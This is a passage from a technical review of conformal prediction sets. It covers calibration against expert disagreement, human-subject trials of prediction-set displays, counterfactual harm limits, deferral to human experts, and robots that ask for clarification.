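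Stutz and colleagues turn the lists into weights. A dermatologist's first choice counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Conditions that share a rank split its weight, and the researchers scale the totals to add up to 1. If one dermatologist lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 1 and psoriasis gets 1.5, which scale to 40% and 60%. A set that contains only psoriasis includes the voted label but covers 60% of the experts' opinion.

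With ordinary calibration on voted labels and a coverage target of 73%, the prediction sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' opinion on average. The sets left out conditions that the dermatologists had considered plausible, including melanoma in one example.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces each calibration example's single label with several random draws from the experts' weights. Suppose the experts' weights for a calibration photograph are 60% husky and 40% malamute, but the classifier gives husky 0.90 and malamute 0.08. With the single voted label, husky, the photograph's LAC score is 0.10. With random draws, malamute comes up about 40% of the time and scores 0.92. Such high scores raise the threshold, so new inputs get larger sets.

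With one label drawn per example, the usual guarantee holds, but the result depends heavily on chance. Drawing more labels makes the result steadier, but repeating the same photograph breaks exchangeability, and the proven coverage falls to 1 − 2α. Observed coverage stayed close to 1 − α, and Stutz and colleagues also give a version that sets aside more calibration data to restore almost the full guarantee. On the skin cases, ten draws per example raised coverage of the experts' opinion to 73%, while average set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57.

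This corrects coverage but doesn't direct the extra labels to cases where doctors disagree. Stutz and colleagues use the same score as LAC, so with the higher threshold each set either grows or stays the same, as it would with a stricter error level. If the model gives one diagnosis a probability of 99%, the set can still contain only that diagnosis, even when dermatologists disagree about the case. Coverage of the voted labels rose too, so the gap between it and coverage of the experts' opinion stayed about the same.

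Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, tested whether prediction set sizes match how much astronomers disagree. Radio galaxies have two main shapes. The glowing regions on either side fade with distance in FRI galaxies and end in bright spots in FRII galaxies. A rare hybrid has one side of each kind, so a set can hold up to three labels. Eight astronomers supplied 4,641 labels for 1,256 images. Including the original catalogue's labels, each image had an average of 4.7 labels.

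For each calibration image, 100 labels were drawn, giving 100 calibrations. A new galaxy's prediction set included every class that at least one of these calibrations admitted. At 87% coverage, set size had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the astronomers' answers. The correlation for a finer conformal measure was no higher, at 0.26. Set size had a correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy from a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible versions of the network.

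Calibrating on the annotators' answers therefore didn't produce a close match here, though the evidence is limited. The test set held about 157 images, so a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.44. Walls and colleagues suggest that set size and the Bayesian entropy measure fundamentally different kinds of uncertainty. They may be right, but two noisy measures of the same thing could also correlate this weakly.

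Set sizes were also very sensitive to the chosen coverage. At 84%, almost every galaxy had a set with one label. At 85%, many had two or three labels, and some had gone directly from one to three. An overseer who reviewed every set with more than one label would have had far more sets to check after that increase of one percentage point.

Walls and colleagues trace part of this to the astronomers' habits. Several said they chose FRII when an image was too blurred to judge, because the most distant visible galaxies are usually of that type. The astronomers could therefore all give a very unclear galaxy the same label, so recorded disagreement would be low where they were least certain. Walls and colleagues propose asking annotators how confident they are and giving doubtful answers less weight. This habit would distort any test that uses disagreement to measure ambiguity, including a comparison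 with ordinary conformal sets.

### Look-alikes and ambiguous questions

Language models show a similar mismatch between their stated uncertainty and how hard a choice is. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to find it among 24. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 for a probability for every piece, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of those probabilities. They didn't build conformal sets, but such probabilities could be used to build them.

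Vaguer instructions made the models less accurate and more uncertain. For GPT-4.1, each step towards vagueness lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points and raised entropy by 0.31 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Making the pieces look more alike, first by going from a board of distinct pieces to the original board and then to one with look-alikes, lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points per step, depending on the model and on whether it saw images or text. Entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats per step. This increase was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.69 nats that a model would add by going from certainty about one piece to an even split between two.

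The models tended to shift probability to a look-alike instead of dividing it between the candidates. With images, replacing distinct pieces with similar ones changed the most probable piece on 38% of turns. The new choice was a look-alike in 79% of those changes, compared with the 15% expected by chance. The highest probability fell by an average of 0.07 when the choice changed and 0.06 when it didn't, so the models were almost as confident in the wrong piece.

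Prediction sets built from these probabilities could stay small on the boards where mistakes were most common. Calibration would enlarge the sets until enough of them contained the right piece, but with a single threshold, it couldn't add the extra labels only on boards with look-alikes.

A warning based on such a signal can do harm. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded placements and asked whether they would accept them. When the model described its piece precisely, people accepted 57% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones. The researchers then used the right answers to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong placements. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, and acceptance of correct ones only to 74%. But when the model's own entropy determined where the doubt appeared, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and 60% of the correct ones, so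 the warnings reduced acceptance of correct placements more than of wrong ones. On the turns in this study, the model's stated confidence had distinguished correct from wrong placements no better than chance.

High uncertainty can also be harmless when a question has more than one right answer. A model asked for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust may be uncertain between granite and mafic rocks. Granite is right for the continents and mafic rocks for the ocean floor, so this uncertainty doesn't indicate an error. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six measures of uncertainty and found that uncertainty predicted errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones like the one about rocks.

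The same measures hardly detected ambiguity. In the AmbigQA dataset, more than half of the questions have several readings. When ambiguous questions from it were paired with unambiguous ones, Llama-3.1-8B had higher uncertainty on the ambiguous question in only 54% to 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 71% to 73%. On two other datasets, even these classifiers reached at most 60%.

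Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used ambiguity as separate information. One of their methods trains two error predictors, one on ambiguous questions and one on unambiguous ones, and weights their outputs by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. Another adds an ambiguity term to the score used to decide which answers to reject. Adding ambiguity improved individual measures by more than 10 points on PRR, a scale for how well a score identifies wrong answers to reject.

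These experiments used fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and an even smaller model to check whether their answers were right. For one dataset, a language model also supplied the ambiguity labels. The gains may not carry over to image classifiers, but the method could be tried there. A second model could learn from annotators' answers to predict how much people will disagree about a photograph, and an overseer could read its prediction alongside the set size. A large set for a photograph that people find clear would suggest a weakness in the classifier.

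## Do people decide better when they are shown prediction sets?

Although set size is only weakly linked to human disagreement, prediction sets could still help people by shortening the list of options or by showing them when to look harder. In most trials so far, people with prediction sets were more accurate than people without help. Whether they were also more accurate than people given a simple list of the classifier's top labels depended on how long the sets were and how hard the task was.

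Results sorted by set size are easy to misread because large sets go to hard inputs, where people make more mistakes even without a set. Measuring how a set affects decisions requires comparing people who see different sets, or none, for the same inputs.

### Sets of varying size against fixed lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks. Participants named an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (ObjectNet), chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions), or said what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to (Few-NERD). Each task had 150 participants, randomly split into three groups of 50. One group worked without help, one saw the classifier's top three labels, and one saw conformal sets built with RAPS.

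To match the coverage of the top-three lists and the conformal sets, the researchers measured how often the top three labels missed the true label on calibration data. They used that rate as the error level for the sets. Participants saw the probability that the suggestions included the right answer (92%, for example), but not the probability of each label. They could choose an answer outside the set (lenient use), and they learned the right answer after each response.

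| Task | Possible labels | Coverage of three-label lists | Coverage of conformal sets | Average conformal set size | Effect against no help | Effect against three-label lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GoEmotions | 10 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Few-NERD | 20 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effects are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. On GoEmotions, participants were 59.1% accurate with conformal sets and 55.4% accurate with three-label lists, an effect of 0.4. All six effects were statistically significant. The three-label lists had slightly higher coverage on the test data, so higher coverage can't explain why participants did better with conformal sets.

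Cresswell and colleagues point out that conformal sets differed from the lists in two other ways. They were shorter on average, and their size carried information about the classifier's uncertainty. We can't tell from the trial how much each difference contributed. A fourth group could have seen the three-label list with the size of the conformal set noted beside it. Any gain over the plain list would then have come from showing that size as a warning.

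The results by set size suggest that most of the benefit came from the shortlist. People with conformal sets gained most over the other groups when the set was a singleton, which in effect gave them an answer that was usually right. The results with two ObjectNet classifiers are also consistent with this. Using the classifier that was 83.3% accurate instead of the one that was 61.1% accurate helped people with conformal sets much more than people with three-label lists, because it turned many of the sets into singletons while the lists still had three labels.

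Participants also chose from the conformal sets about as often as the stated coverage. On GoEmotions they did so 92% of the time, exactly the stated figure, while people with three-label lists chose from them 94% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the set size may show people more clearly when to trust a set. But someone who ignored the set in a random 8% of cases would also match the stated figure, so the match doesn't show that people chose outside the set when it lacked the right label.

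People with prediction sets didn't always do better than the classifier alone. On ObjectNet, every group beat the classifier's top label, including the group without help. On GoEmotions, the classifier alone was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more than people with conformal sets, and it also beat every group on Few-NERD. The sets didn't reliably save time either. They clearly made people faster on Few-NERD, but on GoEmotions the group without help was fastest.

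### Are large sets harmful, or only the inputs that get them?

In all three tasks, people were less accurate on inputs with larger conformal sets. This correlation alone is weak evidence about the effect of showing the sets, because people in the group without help, who never saw a set, were also less accurate on the inputs that would have received large ones.

This supports using set size as a warning, because inputs that were hard for the classifier tended to be hard for the participants too. It doesn't contradict the weak correlations that Hagos and Lundström found between set size and annotator disagreement. Average accuracy can fall steadily as sets get larger even when set size predicts little about a single input. Errors can also occur without disagreement, when people all give the same wrong answer.

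A follow-up on GoEmotions comes closer to testing whether larger sets themselves make people less accurate. Cresswell and colleagues kept the classifier and the error level but built the sets with a less efficient version of RAPS, which raised their average size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. A new group of 50 people saw these larger sets and was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the original group. At any given set size, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-label sets, on which people did best.

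The stable accuracy at each set size suggests that larger sets do make people less accurate. If set size had no effect, accuracy at each size would shift when a procedure gave singletons to different comments. Suppose a task has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard comments, which people judge correctly 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, whatever the set size. If a procedure gives singletons to the easy and medium comments, accuracy is 70% on singletons and 40% on larger sets. If it gives singletons only to the easy comments, accuracy is 80% on singletons and 50% on larger sets, even though people's answers are the same and overall accuracy is still 60%.

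If size had no effect, then, moving comments from singletons to larger sets should have raised accuracy at each size. Instead, accuracy at each size stayed about the same while overall accuracy fell, as we would expect if larger sets do some harm. But the evidence is weak. The difference of 2.2 percentage points is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison was also not preregistered, and the second group joined later, so people were not randomly assigned to the sets they saw.

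### Ordinary and corrupted photographs

The tasks in that trial had at most 20 labels. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a preregistered experiment with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, where sets can become very long. They divided 600 people among four displays: no predictions, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, and a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%. Only the top-label and top-ten displays included the classifier's probabilities. Participants could search the full list of labels for another answer.

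Each person labelled 16 photographs, four ordinary and 12 corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost. The classifier had not been trained or calibrated on images corrupted in these ways. The researchers also divided the photographs by difficulty and by whether each photograph's prediction set was small or large for its group. They counted a photograph as hard if the classifier gave its true label a probability below about 49%.

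Over all photographs, accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The gaps were wider on hard ordinary photographs with smaller sets, which averaged 8 labels. Accuracy there was 74.2% with prediction sets, 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top label, though the margins of error overlap. On hard ordinary photographs with larger sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with prediction sets was only 52.8%.

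Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger sets demanded more mental effort. That is plausible, but the small and large sets came from different photographs, so the drop from 74.2% to 52.8% may be due to the photographs.

Easy corrupted photographs give better evidence that a display can make people's decisions worse. All three displays always contained the true label for these photographs, and people were randomly assigned to a display. They were right 89.6% of the time with the top label, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with prediction sets. The sets averaged 5 labels for half of the photographs and 28 for the other half. The extra labels may have distracted people, but the prediction sets also lacked probabilities, which could explain part of the difference. Someone who sees ten labels with a 95% probability beside the first has an easier choice than someone who sees five labels without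 probabilities.

The prediction sets helped most on hard corrupted photographs, but only when the sets were smaller. The percentages in brackets are how often each display contained the true label.

| Display | Accuracy where sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy where sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label | 16.9% (0%) | 40.9% (10%) |
| Top ten labels | 36.3% (60%) | 30.1% (20%) |
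| Prediction set | 45.1% (90%) | 51.1% (90%) |

With prediction sets, people did slightly better on the photographs with 91 labels than on those with 30 (last row), but they also found the photographs with 91 labels much easier without help (first row). The sets therefore raised accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on the photographs with 30 labels and did nothing on those with 91. Unlike in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the classifier was more uncertain about the photographs that people found easier. A rule that sent only the photographs with the largest sets to people for closer study would have picked the ones they already handled better. Each column covers only ten photographs, so other photographs might show a different pattern.

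The advantage on corrupted photographs also depended on the sets still containing the true label. Calibrating on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee coverage on corrupted ones, and Zhang and colleagues report that coverage was typically around 80% in other samples, below the 90% in this test. With lower coverage, people who relied on the sets would probably have done worse. On the corrupted photographs, 48% of the people shown prediction sets relied on them for every answer, choosing only labels in the set. Among people shown the top ten labels instead, 25% chose only from those.

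People also seem to have been poor judges of how much each display helped them. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for prediction sets, but the extra bonus they earned with each display was less than a dollar. Whether users like prediction sets is therefore a poor guide to whether the sets improve their decisions.

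### The same photograph with sets of every size

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023 preprint, published at ICML 2024) varied the set size for the same photograph. Their dataset, ImageNet16H-PS, contains 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. They paired each photograph with every set that a conformal method could build from one classifier, which gave 16 sets per photograph and 19,200 pairs in all. A photograph of a cat might appear with {cat}, {cat, dog}, {cat, dog, bear} and so on, up to all 16 categories.

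People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Strict use, where people had to choose from the set, beat lenient use, where they could choose any label, at every error level that was a serious candidate. The researchers explained this by noting that, under lenient use, people found the true label when it was outside the set less often than they chose a wrong label when the true one was in the set. But some of those wrong labels were also in the set, so people could have made the same mistakes under strict use. The comparison therefore overstates what people lost by being free to leave the set, though the measured advantage of strict use doesn't depend on this explanation.

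The study also tests monotonicity, the assumption that if two nested sets both contain the true label, the smaller one is at least as easy to decide from. Interventional monotonicity requires this only on average, so if many people label a photograph of a cat, at least as many should be right with {cat, dog} as with {cat, dog, bear}. Counterfactual monotonicity requires it for each individual answer, so a person who picks cat from the larger set would also have picked it from the smaller one, with everything else unchanged.

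The counterfactual version makes it much quicker to find the best error level. With 120 calibration photographs there are 120 possible thresholds, and an ordinary search would have to test each one on people. Suppose the system starts with the middle threshold and the person picks the true label. Under the assumption, they would also have been right with every smaller set that contains that label. Under strict use, they would certainly have been wrong with every set that doesn't contain it. If the person picks a wrong label although the true one is in the set, the assumption implies that they would also have been wrong with every larger set.

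Each answer thus determines the outcome for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers are enough for all 120. Trying poor thresholds during the search loses some accuracy. For m thresholds, the proven upper bound on this loss grows with the square root of log m instead of the square root of m.

### How well monotonicity holds

Nobody can check counterfactual monotonicity directly, because a person can label a photograph for the first time only once, but the interventional version can be tested. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez divided the photographs into five groups of similar difficulty and looked only at sets that contained the true label. In the three hardest groups, both the better and the worse half of participants were more accurate with smaller sets. On the easiest photographs, people were almost always right with any set, so size made little difference. Straitouri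 and colleagues later found the same pattern in their paper on counterfactual harm, where they separated the photographs by true label.

These results favour the assumption, but the method doesn't fully separate size from difficulty. If the classifier ranks a photograph's true label ninth, only sets of nine or more labels contain it, so the photograph counts only towards the results for large sets. If people also tend to find such photographs hard, accuracy will seem to fall with set size even if size has no effect.

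Sorting photographs by difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers measured difficulty by how often people were right about a photograph across all its sets, including those without the true label. A photograph could therefore count as difficult because the classifier ranked its true label low, even if people recognised it easily. Comparing accuracy across sets for each photograph separately, then averaging the differences, would be better. With about ten answers per pair, the result for one photograph would be very noisy, but the average over 1,200 could still be precise.

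The success of the faster search is weaker evidence for counterfactual monotonicity, because the search can work even when the assumption fails. Versions that used the assumption lost less accuracy during the search than versions without it, which suggests that it is at least roughly true. But the researchers then broke the assumption on purpose by shuffling right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label. Even when they did this for every photograph, the threshold found by one version of the search gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible.

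Monotonicity applies only to nested sets. Even there, the decoy effects described earlier could violate it, because adding a plainly wrong label may make a similar label look better.

### When a set turns a right answer into a wrong one

Even when prediction sets raise average accuracy, they can cause counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person who would have answered correctly alone answers incorrectly with the set. Straitouri and colleagues measure this harm as the share of all cases in which it occurs.

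Monotonicity makes it possible to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. Working alone is the same as choosing from the full list of labels, and every prediction set is part of that list. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a person who would be right alone is also right with any set that contains the true label. Harm can then occur only when the set leaves the true label out:

harm = P(right alone and true label not in the set)

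Designers can calculate both parts of this expression from data they can collect in advance on people's unaided answers and the sets the system would have shown.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 76 of 100 cases, and the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis in 92. In 3 of the 8 cases where the set omits it, the doctor would have been right alone, so harm is 3%. If the doctor is right in 85 cases with the sets, then using them added 12 correct diagnoses and lost 3, a net gain of 9.

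The weaker, interventional version yields only a range:

P(right alone and true label not in the set) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone and true label not in the set) + P(wrong alone and true label in the set)

In the example, the doctor alone is wrong in 19 of the 92 cases where the set contains the true diagnosis. Interventional monotonicity implies that showing the sets won't increase this number on average, but the doctor could make the 19 mistakes on different cases. In the worst case, the doctor would have got all 19 of those cases right alone, so harm lies between 3% and 22%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range is often this wide in practice.

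A trial with real users would narrow the range of possible harm. If users were 85% accurate, for example, they would make 15 mistakes in 100 cases, and 8 of those would be unavoidable because the set lacks the true diagnosis. At most 7 mistakes could then come from cases where the set contains the true diagnosis, and harm couldn't exceed 10%.

### What limiting harm costs

To keep harm below a chosen limit, Straitouri and colleagues extend conformal calibration. They count the calibration cases in which the person was right alone but the set omits the true label. If there are c such cases among n, a threshold is acceptable when

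(c + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case will be harmful. With 120 calibration cases, up to five can be harmful if the limit is 5%, and none can be if it is 1%. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, average harm then stays within the limit. Under interventional monotonicity, the method also has to limit the second term of the range above, which rules out more thresholds.

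The researchers tested this on ImageNet16H with five classifiers and simulated users, then on the real answers in ImageNet16H-PS. Every threshold caused some harm unless the system always returned the full list, which doesn't help users. On the noisier photographs, the most accurate thresholds exceeded the 1% limit, so keeping to the limit lowered accuracy. On photographs with less noise, high accuracy and low harm hardly conflicted.

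Some of this loss of accuracy comes from having few calibration examples. With small samples, the method rejected many thresholds that would have met the limit. Larger samples let it accept thresholds with harm close to 1%, and in the simulations these happened to be among the most accurate. A designer with enough data may therefore lose little accuracy by setting a harm limit of 1%, at least on a task like this one.

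The limit applies to average harm and counts all mistakes equally. A system could meet a 1% limit while most of the harm fell on patients with one rare disease, or on patients for whom a wrong diagnosis is fatal. Straitouri and colleagues leave weighing mistakes by their consequences to future work.

Lenient use, which lets people keep their own answer, doesn't prevent harm either. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people without predictions were right on 52.2% of the hard corrupted photographs with the largest sets, while people who saw the top ten labels were right on only 30.1%. Since the two groups were comparable, the list must have spoiled about 22 more answers in every 100 than it corrected. It contained the true label only 20% of the time, and many people evidently trusted it over their own judgment.

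*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) protects the labels a person has already proposed, but this doesn't help enough either. If the true label is melanoma, someone who proposes {melanoma} and gets back {melanoma, mole} can still see the right answer but may now choose mole.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

Prediction sets can improve people's accuracy on average but reduce it for some classes or groups. On ObjectNet, the classifier was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones. People shown its prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help, although the sets raised accuracy overall. If a classifier performs worse for one group of patients, its sets could also mislead doctors about that group.

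One proposed remedy is to calibrate separately for each group so that coverage is equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this by measuring the decisions people made after seeing the sets, which earlier fairness work had left out. Sets with equal coverage increased disparities between groups more than ordinary conformal sets did. Disparities were smaller when set sizes were similar across groups.

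An invented example shows how this can happen. A classifier works better for group A than for group B. With one threshold for everyone, coverage is 94% for A and 86% for B. When the set contains the true label, people pick it 85% of the time for A and 80% for B, so their accuracy is about 80% for A and 69% for B. Separate thresholds bring coverage to 90% for both groups by shortening A's sets and lengthening B's. If people now pick the true label, when the set contains it, 92% of the time for A and 72% for B, accuracy is about 83% for A and 65% for B, and the gap grows from 11 to 18 percentage points.

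This result changes what we can conclude from the 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues, who matched the coverage of the lists and the sets to make the comparison fair. Groups with equal coverage may not get equal help, because a set that contains the true label and six others helps less than a set that contains only the true label.

We can't attribute the smaller disparities to equal set sizes alone, because changing the size of a group's sets also changes their coverage and the labels they contain. Equal sizes also weaken the warning. If the classifier is less reliable for group B, an overseer could learn this from larger sets, but not from sets kept as short as those for group A. A singleton would then be wrong more often for a patient in group B than for one in group A.

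### No trial has tested confusable labels at equal size

None of these experiments kept set size the same while varying how easily people confuse the labels in the set. The classifier chose the labels in Cresswell and colleagues' three-label lists, and the analysis didn't compare lists of similar labels with lists of dissimilar ones. Zhang and colleagues grouped photographs by set size and difficulty, but not by which labels the sets contained. In ImageNet16H-PS, each photograph has only one set of each size, so no photograph appears with both {cat, dog} and {cat, oven}.

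Existing data can't easily fill this gap. If a comparison of the two-label sets in ImageNet16H-PS showed that people did worse with {cat, dog} than with {cat, oven}, the photographs could be the cause rather than the labels. A photograph that leads a classifier to return {cat, dog} probably looks somewhat like both animals, so people might struggle with it whatever the second label was. Comparisons by set size have the same problem.

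A direct test would show people the same photograph of a husky, randomly giving some the set {husky, malamute} and others {husky, tabby cat}. Both sets have two labels and contain the true one, so a difference in accuracy could come only from the second label. For the invented husky viewer, the model of human choice described earlier predicts 67% accuracy with the first set and 98% with the second, but no trial has checked such a prediction on real people.

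To test whether the set works as a warning, the same experiment could let participants ask for a clearer photograph or a second opinion. People who see {husky, malamute} might get the breed wrong more often but also ask for help more often. The trials above mainly recorded answers and response times, so they can't show whether a set led people to seek help when they needed it.

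## When should set size send a case to a human?

In the experiments described so far, a person looked at every case. Many systems instead let the classifier decide most cases alone and pass only some to a person, which is called deferral. The usual rule is to accept the classifier's answer if the prediction set has one label and refer the case if it has two or more. This rule doesn't directly limit the error rate among the accepted answers, which nobody checks.

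### Choosing the expert as well as the case

A hospital with several experts also has to decide who gets each referred case. One approach trains a model to decide both when to refer a case and to whom, which usually requires every expert to label thousands of examples. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid this training. When the prediction set contains only one label, their system accepts it. For larger sets, it takes each expert's confusion matrix, keeps only the labels in the set, and calculates the expert's accuracy within that smaller table. They call this measure "segregativity", and the system sends the case to the expert with the highest value.

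Suppose the set is {husky, malamute}, and each expert has already labelled 20 dogs of each breed. A breeder mixed up 4 of the 40 dogs and a vet mixed up 14, so their segregativities are 90% and 65%. The case goes to the breeder, even if the vet is better at identifying animals in general. But the measure excludes answers outside the set. An expert who called half the dogs wolves and identified the rest correctly would score 100% and get the case instead of the breeder.

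Bary and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs in seven classes. These are the results with one classifier, ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Best single expert | Classifier with deferral | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 91.68% | 98.95% | 99.22% | 49% |
| HAM10000 | 81.15% | 80.58% | 89.58% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10H, the best trained alternative was slightly more accurate, at 99.62%, but it deferred every image and needed 50,000 labels per expert instead of 1,500. On HAM10000, a trained alternative reached 89.15% while deferring 15% of the images, partly because it trained the classifier for longer. The singleton rule needed more than twice as many referrals for about the same accuracy. The nine experts on HAM10000 were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

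These accuracies combine the mistakes of the classifier and the experts. On HAM10000, about 10.4% of the final answers were wrong, and the system accepted 61% of the images without review. The share of unreviewed answers that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from zero, if the experts made all the mistakes, to 17%, if the classifier made them all. The chosen error level doesn't determine where the share falls in that range, because Bary and colleagues picked the level that gave the highest overall accuracy.

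### Robots that ask before acting

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the singleton rule to robots with a system called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps the options above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if both bowls remain, it asks the person to choose.

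KnowNo guarantees that the robot completes a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%. The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right action when it is in the set and stops the robot when it is missing. Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples and a slightly stricter error level so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for a particular calibration set.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.4. The resulting threshold covers the entire sequence.

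KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. Ren and colleagues try to limit requests for help by keeping the average prediction set small, but the robot asks for help whenever a set has more than one option. The singleton-optimised score from Wang and colleagues suits this robot better because it directly penalises sets with more than one option.

Later tests were much less favourable. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions with the help of language models. In one pair, the clear instruction is for coffee in a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one is for coffee in a mug when the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass mug. A robot should ask which mug the person wants, but it usually shouldn't ask which appliance to use when an instruction to toast bread doesn't name one.

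KnowNo and two similar methods tended to ask about nearly every instruction or almost none, whether or not it was ambiguous. Ivanova and colleagues also compared the prediction sets with the objects a person would hesitate between. The overlap, measured as the number of shared options divided by the number in either set, never reached 20%. With KnowNo, the ambiguous instruction got a larger set than its clear counterpart in only 16% of pairs for GPT-4 and 40% for Llama-3-8B. (Their discussion puts this figure below 10%, which contradicts their own table.)

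In a simpler method, the model gave one answer and labelled it "certain" or "uncertain". This method captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods in most tests, but it was no better at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues suspect the models gave their first choice far too much probability, leaving only one option in most sets. The models in these tests are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

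Task difficulty also matters. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on 300 of its original, simpler tasks, it succeeded in 79% and asked for help in 80%, in line with the original results. Only 170 of the 300 instructions were ambiguous, so the robot must have asked for help with at least 70 of the 130 clear ones.

### Asking a question when the set is large

A system can also ask the user for more information instead of handing over the decision. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for image search. The user supplies a picture and a requested change, such as "make it more formal", which many images could satisfy. The system returns its prediction set if it has at most five images. Otherwise it asks a clarifying question, and it can ask up to three.

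The system picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose eight images are equally likely. A question about the background that splits them into two groups of four removes one bit of uncertainty whatever the answer. A question that separates one image from the other seven removes only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually leave seven candidates.

The design is sensible, but the paper's numbers can't support it because every results table is marked as a placeholder. The claim that coverage still holds after each answer is also doubtful, because the thresholds come from queries without clarification, while the final sets depend on the user's answers and on when the system stopped asking. KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences to avoid this kind of problem.

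### What 95% coverage allows among singletons

Suppose a system sends a case to a human unless its prediction set contains exactly one label. It handles 1,000 cases with 95% coverage, so 50 sets lack the true label. If 800 sets have one label, all 50 misses could be among them, and 6.25% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong. With the same coverage but only 100 single-label sets, 50% of the unreviewed answers could be wrong.

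With two possible labels, we can calculate the error rate exactly. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining misses must be singletons. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the formula:

error among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

If 20 of the 1,000 sets are empty and 800 are singletons, the error rate among singletons is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.80 = 3.75%. A hospital can estimate this by counting sets, without knowing any true labels. With more than two labels, the formula gives only an upper limit, because a set of two or more can also miss the true label.

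The formula is exact for a version of conformal prediction that receives each true label before the next case. In split conformal prediction, actual coverage may differ from the target. If it is 93% instead of 95%, 70 of 1,000 sets miss the true label, and up to 70 of the 800 singletons (8.75%) could be wrong.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example with two labels and 90% coverage. If 90% of the sets contain both labels, the other 10% can all be wrong singletons. The coverage guarantee still holds, but a system that accepts singletons and sends the other cases to a human would then accept only wrong answers.

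A stricter error level doesn't always make singletons more reliable. If lowering it from 5% to 2% reduces the number of singletons in 1,000 cases from 800 to 200, the possible number of unreviewed mistakes falls from 50 to 20, but the possible error rate among singletons rises from 6.25% to 10%. Coverage therefore helps a hospital limit the total number of unreviewed mistakes, but it is of little help to a doctor deciding how far to trust a singleton.

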